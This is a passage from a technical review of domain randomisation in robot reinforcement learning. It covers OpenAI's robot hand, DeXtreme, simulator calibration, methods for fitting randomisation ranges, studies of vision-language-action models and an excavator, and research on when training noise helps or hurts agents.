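A more detailed probe predicted which of eight equal intervals, each about 2 mm wide, contained the cube's size. After five seconds, the probe's remaining uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between about four intervals, and it fell little after that. The policy therefore encoded only a rough estimate of the cube's size.

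The probe was also more accurate on policies trained with broader randomisation. For block size, its accuracy rose from 68% for the small ADR policy to 83% for the XL policy. As in OpenAI's other comparisons of ADR entropy, the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. If the team tested each policy on its own ranges, wider ranges would also have made large and small blocks easier to tell apart.

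### Information that a policy stores but may not use

A probe can show that information about cube size is present, but not that the policy uses it. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested this distinction on other robot policies in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. In one simulated task, a robot picked up a block from one of several trays and later had to return it to the same tray. The researchers created pairs of situations in which the robot's current observations were identical but its memory recorded different original trays.

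Changing the memory changed the robot's action in all 64 pairs, but the robot reliably chose the correct tray for both memories in only 20. In a different task, changing the memory changed the action in all 24 pairs but never changed which tray the robot chose.

OpenAI's memory wipe has a similar limitation. It shows that the policy needs something in its memory, but that could be information about the physics or just the cube's speed, since the policy receives positions but not speeds. A more specific test would put the same cube in the same position twice, giving the policy a memory formed while handling a large cube the first time and a small cube the second. If the fingers opened wider with the large-cube memory, the policy would be using its estimate of size.

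### Meta-learning, or recognising familiar variation?

OpenAI calls the policy's behaviour "emergent meta-learning". Meta-learning means learning to learn, and "emergent" means nobody programmed or directly rewarded it. In its announcement, OpenAI suggests that a network of limited size cannot memorise solutions for an unlimited variety of environments, so it has to develop its own learning algorithm. Readers could take this to mean that the policy can learn about unfamiliar conditions in general.

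The paper defines meta-learning much more narrowly, as learning about the dynamics of the environment. OpenAI says other researchers call this online system identification. On this reading, the policy learned to estimate properties that varied in training, such as the size of the cube, and to adjust its movements to them.

Theory supports the narrower reading. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), Ortega, Wang and colleagues argue that training a system with memory on many tasks leads it to behave as if it were doing Bayesian inference, starting with a probability for each possible task and updating these probabilities as evidence arrives. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues found that agents trained on prediction and simple gambling tasks closely resembled the ideal Bayesian solution in both behaviour and internal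 workings.

An ideal Bayesian agent is optimal only for the tasks it considers possible. If it trained on cubes between 49 and 66 mm wide, it gives a 75 mm cube a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that. At best, it will treat the cube as a 66 mm one. A neural network only approximates this ideal, so it may extrapolate sensibly, but the theory gives no reason to expect that it will.

Most of OpenAI's measurements fit the narrower reading. The redrawn physics stayed within the training ranges, and OpenAI probed for properties that training had varied. The exception is the test with a broken joint, in which the policy improved over 50 flips. This suggests that it could adjust to a fault that was not among the randomised properties, though training with joints that responded poorly to commands may have helped.

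A memory doesn't guarantee robustness beyond the training range. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, policies designed to adapt through memory generalised less well than ordinary ones, partly because they were difficult to train. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) had better results in *LocoFormer*, where they trained a walking policy with a memory of up to about 18 seconds on a huge variety of simulated robots. They then tested it in simulation with randomisation twice as strong as in training, using 50,000 trials for each setting. Robots stayed upright longer when the policy had more time to adapt beforehand, which is measured evidence of adaptation beyond the training range. The same policy also learned to walk on a real robot with a locked knee or shortened legs but, as with OpenAI's giraffe, the researchers give no success counts.

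OpenAI's hand could adapt only through its memory, because its weights stayed fixed after training. Adjusting the weights during use as well may improve adaptation. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated walking policy that estimates features of its environment as it moves. Turning on this estimation improved performance in changed conditions, and continuing to adjust the network's weights during use improved it further.

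### What a decisive test would need

Zhang and colleagues decided which pairs to include before seeing how the robot acted, never replaced excluded pairs, and counted the result of every included pair. OpenAI could have tested the hand in a similar way by choosing the disturbances in advance, measuring the glove's friction and the force of each poke, and comparing them with the training ranges. The team could also have interleaved disturbed and undisturbed trials, just as the 2018 ablation interleaved its trials, and counted the successes in both.

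Researchers would also need a policy trained without randomisation for comparison. Any policy that observes the cube 12 times a second may be able to correct for a poke, so recovering from one doesn't show that randomisation helped. On the real hand, however, a policy trained without randomisation may perform too poorly for a disturbance to lower its score much, as happened with the block in 2018. Researchers could make this comparison in simulation, where both policies work, and use the real hand to compare policies trained on narrower and wider ranges of randomisation. For each policy, they would measure how much a disturbance reduced its score compared with an undisturbed run.

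Ten trials per condition would be too few to reliably detect even a halving of the success rate. The best policy completed half a scramble in 60% of its trials. If a glove cut that to 30%, the team would need about 42 trials with the glove and 42 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance threshold.

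## Do later robots owe their success to randomisation or to better simulators?

OpenAI's robot hand improved when the team widened the randomisation, and also when they gave the simulated fingers more realistic joints. Later laboratories have usually done both at once, so when a robot works, it is hard to tell which of the two it needed. To separate them, researchers would train policies in a crude simulator and in an accurate one, with and without randomisation in each, and test all four on the same robot. Most published experiments include only part of this comparison.

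### The block task on a cheaper hand

In *DeXtreme* (2022), Handa, Allshire and colleagues repeated OpenAI's block task at the chipmaker NVIDIA with different equipment. Their Allegro Hand has four fingers, 16 motorised joints and a fixed wrist, and costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand. Three ordinary colour cameras and a neural network tracked the 6.5 cm cube without markers. They trained in the Isaac Gym simulator on eight graphics processors, whereas OpenAI had used a cluster of 400 servers.

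The scoring rules were almost the same as OpenAI's, but the targets included tilted orientations, which OpenAI had left out, and a trial could continue past 50 targets.

The team's version of ADR follows OpenAI's procedure with slightly different settings. But its ranges start with some width instead of none, and engineers choose each property's step size by hand. During training, the range for the cube's friction grew from 0.3–0.9 to 0.01–1.6 times the default. The simulator couldn't change masses or sizes during a run, so those ranges stayed fixed.

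Some of the noise imitated faults that the team had seen on the real system. For example, the cameras' estimate of the cube's position occasionally jumped when the fingers hid the cube, so in training the policy sometimes received a completely random position. In some episodes this happened at nearly a third of all steps.

Handa and colleagues ran 30 trials of their best ADR policy and 30 of a policy with manually tuned ranges, in sets of ten on different days:

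| Trials | ADR, mean | ADR, median | Manual ranges, mean | Manual ranges, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 27.8 | 14 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Second set | 26.6 | 20.5 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| Third set | 20.8 | 12 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| All 30 | 25.1 | 17 | 12.2 | 10 |

The ADR policy's mean is twice as high, but much of the difference comes from a few very long runs, one of which reached 112 targets. If we pair the trials as before, the ADR policy wins about 63 of every 100 pairs, a split that would occur by chance about 7% of the time. That probability falls to about 1% in a test that compares the means, which gives more weight to the long runs. ADR was probably better, but by less than the means suggest. The ADR policy also trained for longer, 60 hours compared with 34 for the manual policy.

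As with OpenAI's tests, the comparison is between individual networks. Handa and colleagues found that policies trained with the same randomisation but different seeds performed quite differently on the real hand. They suspect that many policies do equally well in simulation and that their differences appear only in reality.

DeXtreme confirms that a heavily randomised policy can transfer from a different simulator to a different hand. It can't show how much randomisation contributed, because the team did not test a policy trained without it. Performance also remained worse on the real hand than in simulation, even with randomisation. The policy with manually set randomisation ranges averaged about 35 successes in simulation, nearly three times its score on the real hand.

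Two accidental tests of robustness had opposite results. The team ran most of its trials with a loose wire in the hand's thumb, and the policies still produced long runs. Training did not randomise joint failures, but it did include random disturbances to the motor commands. When the palm carried grippy tape left over from another project, the cube stopped sliding and the fingers moved aggressively. The engineers adapted the robot to the policy by removing the tape.

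### Measure first, then randomise

OpenAI calibrated its simulator before randomising it, and this has become common practice for robot hands. *AdaDexTrack* (2026) drives each joint of the real robot back and forth, records how it moves, and replays the same commands in the simulator. It adjusts the stiffness and damping of each simulated joint until the movements match. It then randomises the robot's properties around the default values, and uses wider ranges for the mass and friction of the objects the robot handles.

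*WM-Craftnet* (2026) uses a similar procedure, after which the simulated joints match the real ones to within 0.2 degrees on average. It uses randomisation to cover the remaining mismatch. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) also combines measured motor properties with randomisation to turn a cube in a real robot hand. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a team at ByteDance measured how the current in each motor relates to the torque it produces. It then added backlash and the motors' limits to the simulator, and randomised those too.

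This division of labour is sensible, but we can't tell how much randomisation contributes unless someone removes it. In *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a hand with 22 joints to move an object to a chosen position and orientation in its grasp. They randomised friction and motor response from half to double their defaults, delayed the camera's readings by up to 150 milliseconds, and pushed the object at random. But their experiments tested other parts of the system, such as a reward for keeping a secure grasp, which raised the real hand's success rate for three targets in a row from 20% to 80%.

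They did test one kind of variety, in simulation. One policy began its training episodes from many different grasps, and another from small variations on a single grasp. Both had 6,842 starting positions, so only the diversity differed. The diverse policy reached its first target in 51.5% of trials that started from grasps neither policy had trained on, compared with 40.1% for the narrow one. When the object started loose on the palm, as it might after a slip, the figures were 72.9% and 33.8%. This is good evidence that variety in training helps a hand recover from unfamiliar positions, but both policies trained with the same physics.

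*Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) comes closer to testing noise itself. During training, random masking makes some joints keep following an old command while others receive the new one. This masking had the largest effect of all the measures the researchers tried for transferring from simulation to reality. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), randomising motor response, joint strength and object size helped policies control hands they had not trained on, but transfer between hands does not necessarily predict transfer from a simulator.

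Success in simulation is a poor guide to which policies will transfer to a real robot. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) measured the friction, inertia and delay of a robot arm's joints and randomised modestly around those values. Their camera-based policy for fitting a drawer into a cabinet succeeded 84% of the time in simulation and 15% on the real arm. For putting a peg in a hole, the success rate was higher on the real arm (85%) than in simulation (55%).

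### Legged robots and the missing motor model

Early research on walking robots suggested that randomisation might not be enough. According to He and Xu, Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that randomising the physics alone did not produce a policy that worked on a real four-legged robot. They first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

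Motors matter so much because a simulator needs the torque at each joint to calculate how a leg will move, but the policy usually commands a joint angle. The resulting torque depends on the motor, its gears and its controller. If the simulator applies that torque instantly, no choice of mass or friction will reproduce the real motor's delay. Engineers have to add the delay to the simulator, as OpenAI did with backlash.

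Hwangbo and colleagues (2019) used a neural network to learn the behaviour of the motors from data. The network replaced the conventional motor model in the simulator, and policies trained there worked on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with no further training. The policies could also get the robot back on its feet after a fall. Xie and colleagues (2020) found that policies for another four-legged robot, the Laikago, could transfer without randomising the physics.

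So randomised physics is not always sufficient or necessary for a walking robot. This may not hold for hands. Researchers can measure a walking robot's motors with no other object present, and the robot's contact with the ground is fairly simple. A hand makes and breaks contact with an object at many points, and the object's surface and softness may be unknown. *Closing the Reality Gap* gives these contacts as a main reason transfer from simulation has been harder for hands than for legs.

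Other walking robots do depend on varied training, because they adapt as they move. In rapid motor adaptation, a method from 2021, one network estimates features of the environment from the robot's recent movements and passes these estimates to the policy. He and Xu report that this let a four-legged robot adjust within a fraction of a second. They also describe Digit, a two-legged robot that walked outdoors using a policy with memory, trained in randomised simulations.

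A 2025 method called ASAP corrects the simulator without working out which part of it is wrong. Engineers run a policy on the real robot and record its states and actions. When they replay those actions in the simulator, the simulated robot drifts away from the recorded path. They then train a second network, $\delta$, to adjust each action so that the simulated robot stays on that path:

$$f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\delta(s_t,a_t)\big)\approx s_{t+1}^{\text{real}}$$

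Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ gives the simulator's next state. For example, if the real knee is weaker than the simulated one, $\delta$ learns to weaken the knee's commands. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator and runs on the real robot without $\delta$, since the real robot already has the weak knee. He and Xu report that the method has worked for agile whole-body movements on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The corrections depend on the recordings, so a movement that the robot never made while being recorded may still go wrong.

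A more detailed simulator doesn't always help. Rizvi and Tomar cite work by Truong and colleagues on robot navigation in which a less faithful simulation led to better transfer. Transfer seems to depend on whether the simulator includes the effects that matter for the task.

### Fitting the ranges to the robot

Between guessing a range and measuring a single value, engineers can let data from the real robot decide what to randomise. Let $\phi$ describe a distribution of simulator settings, such as the centre and width of each range, and let $\pi_\phi$ be the policy trained on it. Two well-known methods choose $\phi$ by different criteria:

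$$\text{SimOpt:}\;\;\min_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho_\phi}\big[D(\tau_\mu,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]\qquad\qquad\text{BayRn:}\;\;\max_\phi\;J_{\text{real}}(\pi_\phi)$$

SimOpt adjusts the distribution of simulators by comparing simulated movements with real ones. Engineers train a policy on the current distribution, then run it on the real robot and in simulators drawn from that distribution. $D$ measures how far each simulated path $\tau_\mu$ is from the real one. The engineers shift the distribution to reduce this distance and repeat the process. They don't need to score the real robot's performance, because the method uses only its movements.

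BayRn uses only the policy's score on the real robot, $J_{\text{real}}$. It trains a policy on one distribution of simulator settings, measures this score, and uses all the scores so far to predict which distribution to try next. The settings can be physically wrong as long as the policy works. This helps when no settings would make the simulator accurate, but every candidate distribution requires a complete training run.

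SimOpt has the opposite weakness. It may closely match details that hardly affect the task. A close match can also be misleading, since a light arm with a weak motor may follow the same path as a heavy arm with a strong one. The guarantees that Fickinger and colleagues proved for fitted ranges have the same difficulty when different settings fit the data equally well.

Language models can also choose the randomisation ranges. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that DrEureka, a system in which a language model writes both the reward and the ranges, matched human-designed configurations for handling objects.

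All these methods reduce randomisation where data is available, which raises the question of how much to keep. In Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum study, measuring two unknown values worked better than randomising over a wide range that contained them. Rizvi and Tomar also tested ranges centred on the measured values, training ten policies for each of 25 combinations of range width and number of measuring runs.

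Once the researchers had made five measuring runs, the best randomisation width was zero. Randomising by 20% either side of the estimate lowered the score by about 18 to 35 points, and randomising by 50% lowered it by 165 to 198. The best policies scored about −340. Noisier sensors required more runs. When the researchers halved the sensor noise, about five runs were enough, and when they doubled it, the estimates kept improving up to nearly fifty.

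The training simulator could match the hidden pendulum exactly, so there was no backlash, delay or unmodelled friction for randomisation to cover. This limits how far the result counts against the practice of measuring a robot and then randomising around the measured values. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful when the simulator's equations are wrong, and they cite two studies of that situation. One, AdaptSim, found that choosing simulator settings to improve performance on the task can work better than matching the real physics as closely as possible.

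*Crossing the Gap* (2020) found that simple forms of randomisation can transfer as well as more complicated ones. Pushing the simulated objects with random forces was competitive with methods that adapt to the real system during use. A random force doesn't represent any particular physical effect, so it can roughly stand in for many effects that the simulator lacks. Jakobi had similarly used extreme variation to compensate for the junction missing from his simulated maze.

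The two sets of results are consistent if measurement works better for properties the simulator represents and randomisation works better for errors it can't represent. That would also explain why the hand projects calibrate joint stiffness but add random pushes, delays and false readings. No experiment described here has tested this rule directly on a real robot by adding a known structural error and comparing the two approaches as the error grows.

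### Which kinds of variation help?

The largest recent comparison on real robots involves a vision-language-action model, a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, trained such a model in simulation on five tasks for two-armed robots, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell. They varied one or more features of the simulated scenes and ran over 10,000 trials on real arms. The averages below are new calculations from their results:

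| Varied in training | Average success on real arms | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 0% and 26% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8% | 0% and 27% |
| Lighting | 13% | 5% and 32% |
| Background and table textures | 15% | 3% and 40% |
| Camera position | 21% | 5% and 42% |
| Table height | 27% | 7% and 50% |
| Table height, camera and textures | 34% | 9% and 60% |
| All five | 38% | 12% and 63% |

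Varying the geometry of the scene helped more than varying its appearance, even though most of the real tests changed the appearance, with new tablecloths, lights, objects and clutter. Jin and colleagues suggest that geometric variation teaches the model to link camera images to where the robot must move. Small errors in the position of the real camera or table probably also affected every trial, and a policy trained with only one camera position would reach for the wrong place each time.

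Moving the simulated camera at every step instead of once per episode raised success on the real arms by about 6 percentage points on average. Changing the textures at every step gave a similar gain, but changing the lighting that often added less than 1 point. Jin and colleagues think that constant change stops the model from relying on a fixed scene. A simpler explanation is that each task had only 100 demonstrations, so changing the scene once per episode gave the model at most 100 backgrounds to learn from.

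These policies learned by imitating demonstrations, so the table is not evidence about reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, the team took a model trained by imitation and trained it further by reinforcement learning. Before the further training, the model averaged 5.6% on the real arms. Reinforcement learning without randomisation raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomisation raised it to 42.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from reinforcement learning itself, and randomisation added a smaller but useful amount.

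The study also varied the quality of the simulator. More realistic images improved transfer, though the gain was marginal beyond a medium setting. Using realistic gravity, friction and bounciness instead of deliberately distorted values helped less than realistic images did. Another way to get realistic images is to reconstruct real scenes from recordings. He and Xu report that policies trained with one such method, SplatSim, succeeded 86% of the time on a real robot, against 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

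Physical variation was more important for an excavator. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (Kadokawa, Alcantara Tacora and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to dig objects out of the ground. For each scoop, the policy uses a depth map to choose where and how deep to dig, and how far to drag the bucket. The simulator represents the soil as separate particles, which is slow but can reproduce soil collapsing around an object.

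They removed one group of randomised properties at a time and tested the resulting policies in simulation on seven obstacle shapes, with five training runs for each version. The policy with everything randomised succeeded in 91.2% of trials. Success fell to 76.5% without variation in the camera, 69.2% without variation in the obstacles and 61.4% without variation in the soil. With all three groups removed, it was 32.5%.

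That experiment also randomised the test conditions, so a policy trained on one kind of soil had to cope with many. The results show that training on a range of conditions helps within that range, as the coverage explanation predicts, but not how the policy would do on soil unlike any in the simulator.

Kadokawa and colleagues tested the most extreme version on a real 12-ton excavator. On I-shaped and L-shaped steel obstacles, the fully randomised policy succeeded more than 90% of the time and the policy without the main randomisation less than 20%. They trained three policies of each type, so this comparison is less likely than OpenAI's to depend on one lucky network.

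But removing randomisation also removed variety in the task itself. Every simulated obstacle was a single box, and no heaps of loose soil covered the ground, so the policy never practised digging an L-shaped beam out of a mound. The experiment shows that varied practice was essential, but not how much of the benefit came from compensating for errors in the simulator's physics.

The excavator also had to learn to handle this variety in stages. Policies that trained on the hardest conditions from the start succeeded about 30% of the time or less, even when the randomisation ranges widened gradually. The successful policy trained first with obstacles on bare ground, then with a thin layer of soil, and finally with partly buried obstacles.

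Improvements to the robot's body can compensate for errors that remain after randomised training. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, Hughes (2026) trained a policy to pick up objects in a simulator with randomised conditions and a rigid gripper. On the real robot, raising the table by 6 mm caused frequent failures. With the rigid gripper, the robot lifted the object in 36.7% of trials and made a safety stop in 53.3%. With a gripper that gives way on contact, the same policy lifted the object in 63.3% of trials, and safety stops fell to 16.7%.

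The percentages are consistent with 30 trials per gripper. If there were 30, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time for lifts and less than 1% of the time for safety stops. The policy had never trained with the soft gripper, so the change of gripper was also a new kind of shift, but one that made mistakes less serious. A few millimetres of give can turn a collision with the table into a light touch, whatever caused the error in height.

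### How good is the evidence?

In the most systematic assessment, He and Xu graded their 185 claims from E0 to E4 by how well the experiment supported each claim, not how well the robot performed. The grade depends on whether the comparison isolates the component that is supposed to help, whether the researchers report how much their results vary, and whether anyone else has replicated the finding.

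The comparison isolated the component in 145 papers (78.4%), but only 15 (8.1%) also reported how much the results varied. Without this, readers can't tell a real improvement from a lucky training run, a problem that also affects OpenAI's ablations and DeXtreme. None of the claims had an independent replication under He and Xu's definition. They cover DeXtreme, so it evidently didn't qualify as a replication, perhaps because it changed the hand, the simulator and the cameras together.

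He and Xu warn that their sample can't be used to estimate how common good evidence is in the field. They chose papers for their relevance, favoured those that tested how a method works, and stopped searching when further papers added no new mechanisms. Papers with a controlled comparison were therefore more likely to get in, so the share across the field may well be lower than 78.4%. The graded papers also stop at July 2026, so they leave out some of the most recent experiments.

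The percentages are even less informative about randomisation in particular. Transfer from simulation to reality is only one of the five kinds that He and Xu cover; the others are between tasks, between robots, from people to robots, and from internet data to robots. Even a well-controlled paper about simulators may have isolated the effect of a learned motor model or a better camera image while leaving randomisation unchanged, just as Lin and colleagues isolated the effect of a reward.

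He and Xu found no controlled study of this question for touch. They expect randomisation alone to work less well for touch than for vision, because simulators get the physics of contact wrong in ways that changing the settings cannot fix. If they are right, a hand that relies on touch will need a better model of contact before randomisation can help much. OpenAI avoided the problem in 2018 by leaving out the hand's touch sensors.

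## When does noise in training make an agent worse?

On OpenAI's robot hand in 2018, every policy trained with some randomisation did better than the policy trained with none. Simple video games can give the opposite result. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) trained some agents in a clean game and others in a noisy version, then tested both groups in the noisy version. The agents from the clean game often scored higher. The name comes from tennis, where a player may master the strokes faster on an indoor court than in the wind.

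### Noise in the rules of a game

Bono and colleagues wrote small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, simple enough for a program to list every state and calculate the probability of every next state for each action. In Pac-Man without added noise, the player always moves in the chosen direction and only the ghosts move at random.

The researchers then added noise to these transition probabilities. If the clean game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, the noisy game does so with probability

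$$T_\delta(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{|S|\,p(s'\mid s,a)+\delta(s,a,s')}{|S|+\sum_{s''}\delta(s,a,s'')}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states. Each $\delta$ is a random number from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The game can now jump to states that no legal move could reach, so a ghost may appear next to the player.

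A probability can't be negative, so the program needs a rule for negative draws. If it replaces them with zero, about 4% of moves end in a random jump under low noise and about 17% under high noise, regardless of the grid's size.

Most of the agents used Q-learning or SARSA, algorithms that keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the researchers averaged their results over 500 agents. On the hardest Pac-Man grid, agents trained in the clean game did better than agents trained with noise at both noise levels, with both algorithms and two methods of exploring. They also did better when the ghosts tended to chase the player, and did as well or better in Pong and Breakout. The effect also appeared without the formula above, as agents trained with ordinary ghosts did better than agents trained with teleporting ghosts when both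 were tested with teleporting ghosts.

Bono and colleagues show the size of these gaps only in graphs of average reward, without listing the scores. Their main comparisons have p-values below 0.001, but with 500 agents in each group, a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation would be enough to produce that result. The agents varied too little for the error bars to be visible, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but it is harder to judge how much they matter.

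How often the effect occurs is also unclear. The abstract's figure of 60 variations (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout) is the number of environments the team built, and 18 of those have no added noise, according to the study's breakdown. MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* says the effect occurs "consistently", but the study reports it only in "several cases" and does not count wins and losses.

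An earlier version of the study, *Look Around!* (2024), includes a test with DQN, an algorithm that replaces the table with a neural network. Fifty agents each trained for 10,000 games of Pac-Man, and the results were consistent with the study's other results. The 2025 version still lists deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

### When noisy training won

The effect reversed in some games. For example, agents trained with noise did better on the easiest Pac-Man grid with randomly moving ghosts. To find out why, Bono and colleagues recorded which combinations of state and action each agent had tried, then calculated the share tried by only one of the two agents.

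In their example of a game where clean training won, this share was close to zero, so both agents had explored the same situations. The share was significantly higher on average in the games where noisy training won. In a video about the study, Bono and Madan (2025) compare this to a tennis player who practises only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand in the wind.

The share also correlated with the advantage of noisy training, at 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. The 2025 version defines this advantage with the opposite sign, but its other results agree with the 2024 definition. Both correlations are modest, and squaring them suggests that exploration accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in rank for Pac-Man and 7% for Pong. The researchers did not control what the agents explored, so something else about the games may have affected both exploration and scores.

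Whatever the cause, it must lie in the learning process. By definition, no policy learned in the clean game can beat the noisy game's best policy in the noisy game. So the agents that trained with noise and lost to agents trained without it had failed to find the best policy available to them.

An invented example shows how noise can cause this. Suppose that one move in Pac-Man earns 10 points more than another, and that after either move there is a 4% chance of a random jump that loses the agent 200 points. The first move is still better by 10 points on average. An agent could discover this by trying each move once if there were no jumps, but the jumps give the outcomes a standard deviation of about 39 points, so the agent needs about 120 tries of each move before the difference reaches two standard errors. An agent with only 1,000 games may not reach a rare situation often enough to try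 both moves that many times.

Noise can also help an agent to learn. In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) built artificial environments with eight states, in which the agent moved to a random wrong state with a set probability at each step. Even a probability of 2% clearly lowered scores during training. In tests without noise, however, agents using the A3C algorithm did better if they had trained with noise, and DQN agents benefited slightly.

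Rajan and colleagues suspect that A3C explored too little and that the noise pushed it into states it would otherwise have missed. They also saw noise improve performance in some Atari games, and point out that a little transition noise has almost the same effect as having the agent occasionally act at random. If they are right about exploration, engineers could get the same benefit by adjusting it directly. The improvement is also not evidence of robustness, because the test in the artificial environments had no noise.

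Both studies fit the rule that noise is useful when it takes an agent to situations it needs to know about and would not otherwise visit. If the agent would visit them anyway, noise mostly makes them harder to learn from.

### Why did randomisation help the robot hand?

The results may conflict because studies differ in how long each random change lasts. In domain randomisation, the simulator usually draws new properties at the start of each episode (*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, 2025), so a policy with memory can learn them during the episode.

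A random jump in Pac-Man gives no information about the next jump, so the agent has nothing to estimate. The jumps also obscure cause and effect. When the player dies just after turning left, the agent can't tell whether the turn or a jump caused the death.

Bono and colleagues drew their noise once per game, but they drew a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. An agent rarely meets the same combination often enough in one game to learn its number. The table-based agents also had no memory of earlier steps, so they could not recognise a particular game's noise. For them, the noise was practically the same as fresh noise at every step.

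This explanation is an interpretation. Neither the game study nor OpenAI's ablations compared the two timings, and the experiments differ in other ways that could explain the results:

- Both groups of game-playing agents had the same number of training games. OpenAI let its randomised policy train until it caught up, which took about 100 years of simulated experience instead of 3.
- The clean game was an accurate model of the test apart from the noise. The hand's simulator had errors that a policy trained without randomisation could come to rely on.
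- A table stores each value separately, so noise cannot smooth it as it can smooth a neural network.

Fresh noise can sometimes help. Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to push an object, adding a new sensor error at every step. The success rate on the real robot fell sharply when they left this error out of training. The real arm had sensor errors too, so the noise also made the simulator more realistic.

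To test the explanation, researchers could vary a single property, such as the strength of a robot's motors, in one simulator. One group of policies would train with a new value at every step, a second with a new value for each episode, and a third with a constant value. Values that change at every step partly cancel out over an episode, so researchers would need to widen their range until both kinds of variation lowered an ordinary policy's score by the same amount. They would train policies with and without memory, for short and long periods, and test them all under each condition.

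If timing matters as suggested, memory should help far more when the randomised value stays fixed for a whole episode. If the losses from fresh noise disappear with longer training, the problem was slow learning; if they persist, the noise has led the policies to settle on worse behaviour.

### Networks that come to need noise

Sometimes a network trained with noise does worse when the noise is removed. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, studied recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. In many of these networks, errors were lowest when the test noise was close to the training level, and rose when the noise was removed.

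Whether networks came to rely on the noise depended on where it entered. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total through an activation function. A common one is $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Networks came to rely on the noise when it entered before this function, but worked best without it when it entered afterwards.

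A neuron whose inputs add up to exactly zero shows the mechanism. Without noise, its output is zero. Now add noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ before the activation function. The function removes the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half, so the average output rises to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\sigma Z)\big]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\sigma$$

where $Z$ is a random number from the standard bell curve. With $\sigma=0.1$, the average output is 0.04. During training, the rest of the network learns to compensate for this extra 0.04. When the noise stops, the compensation remains and the network's answers are consistently off.

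Training can also push neurons toward the threshold at zero, because this helps the network give steady answers. Near zero, the function cuts off part of the noise, so the output's standard deviation is only about $0.58\sigma$, compared with the full $\sigma$ far above zero. This benefit disappears if the noise enters after the function, because the function can't reduce it.

The networks computed mathematical functions, steered a simulated particle through a maze, tracked a position and performed simple tasks from neuroscience. They learned from correct answers, not from rewards, and none controlled a robot. The noise was added inside the network, whereas domain randomisation changes the simulator. But a policy's sensor noise also passes through activation functions, so a policy could come to depend on noise in a similar way. The wheeled robot that Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved under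 double noise failed in a comparable way, because it needed the noise to push its light signals over a threshold.

OpenAI's hand showed no sign of this problem. Its motion-capture system was far more precise than the simulated sensors, yet the policy trained with observation noise did at least as well as the one trained without it. Engineers can easily check whether a policy depends on noise by turning the noise down in simulation and seeing whether the score falls.

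Very low training noise produced no such preference. The more noise Eckstein and Srinivasan used in training, the worse their function-computing networks performed, even at the noise level where those networks did best. But training on the maze became unstable with too little noise.

### How wide should the ranges be?

Properties that stay fixed for an episode can also vary too much. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* compares no randomisation with four range widths, using three learning algorithms on 18 simulated tasks such as walking and spinning an object with a finger. The researchers tested the policies in 15 fixed environments whose properties all differed noticeably from the defaults. The values below are multiples of the default:

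| Range | Mass | Joint damping | Motor strength | Friction | Length of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.5 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.7 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Broad | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.5–1.8 | 0.3–3 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.3–2 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Test values | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.5–2 | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.3–1.5 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

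Agents trained with the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently do better than those trained with the narrow or moderate ones, even though the broad and extensive ranges contain all the test values and the narrow ranges contain none. On the finger-spinning task, narrow randomisation worked well with all three algorithms.

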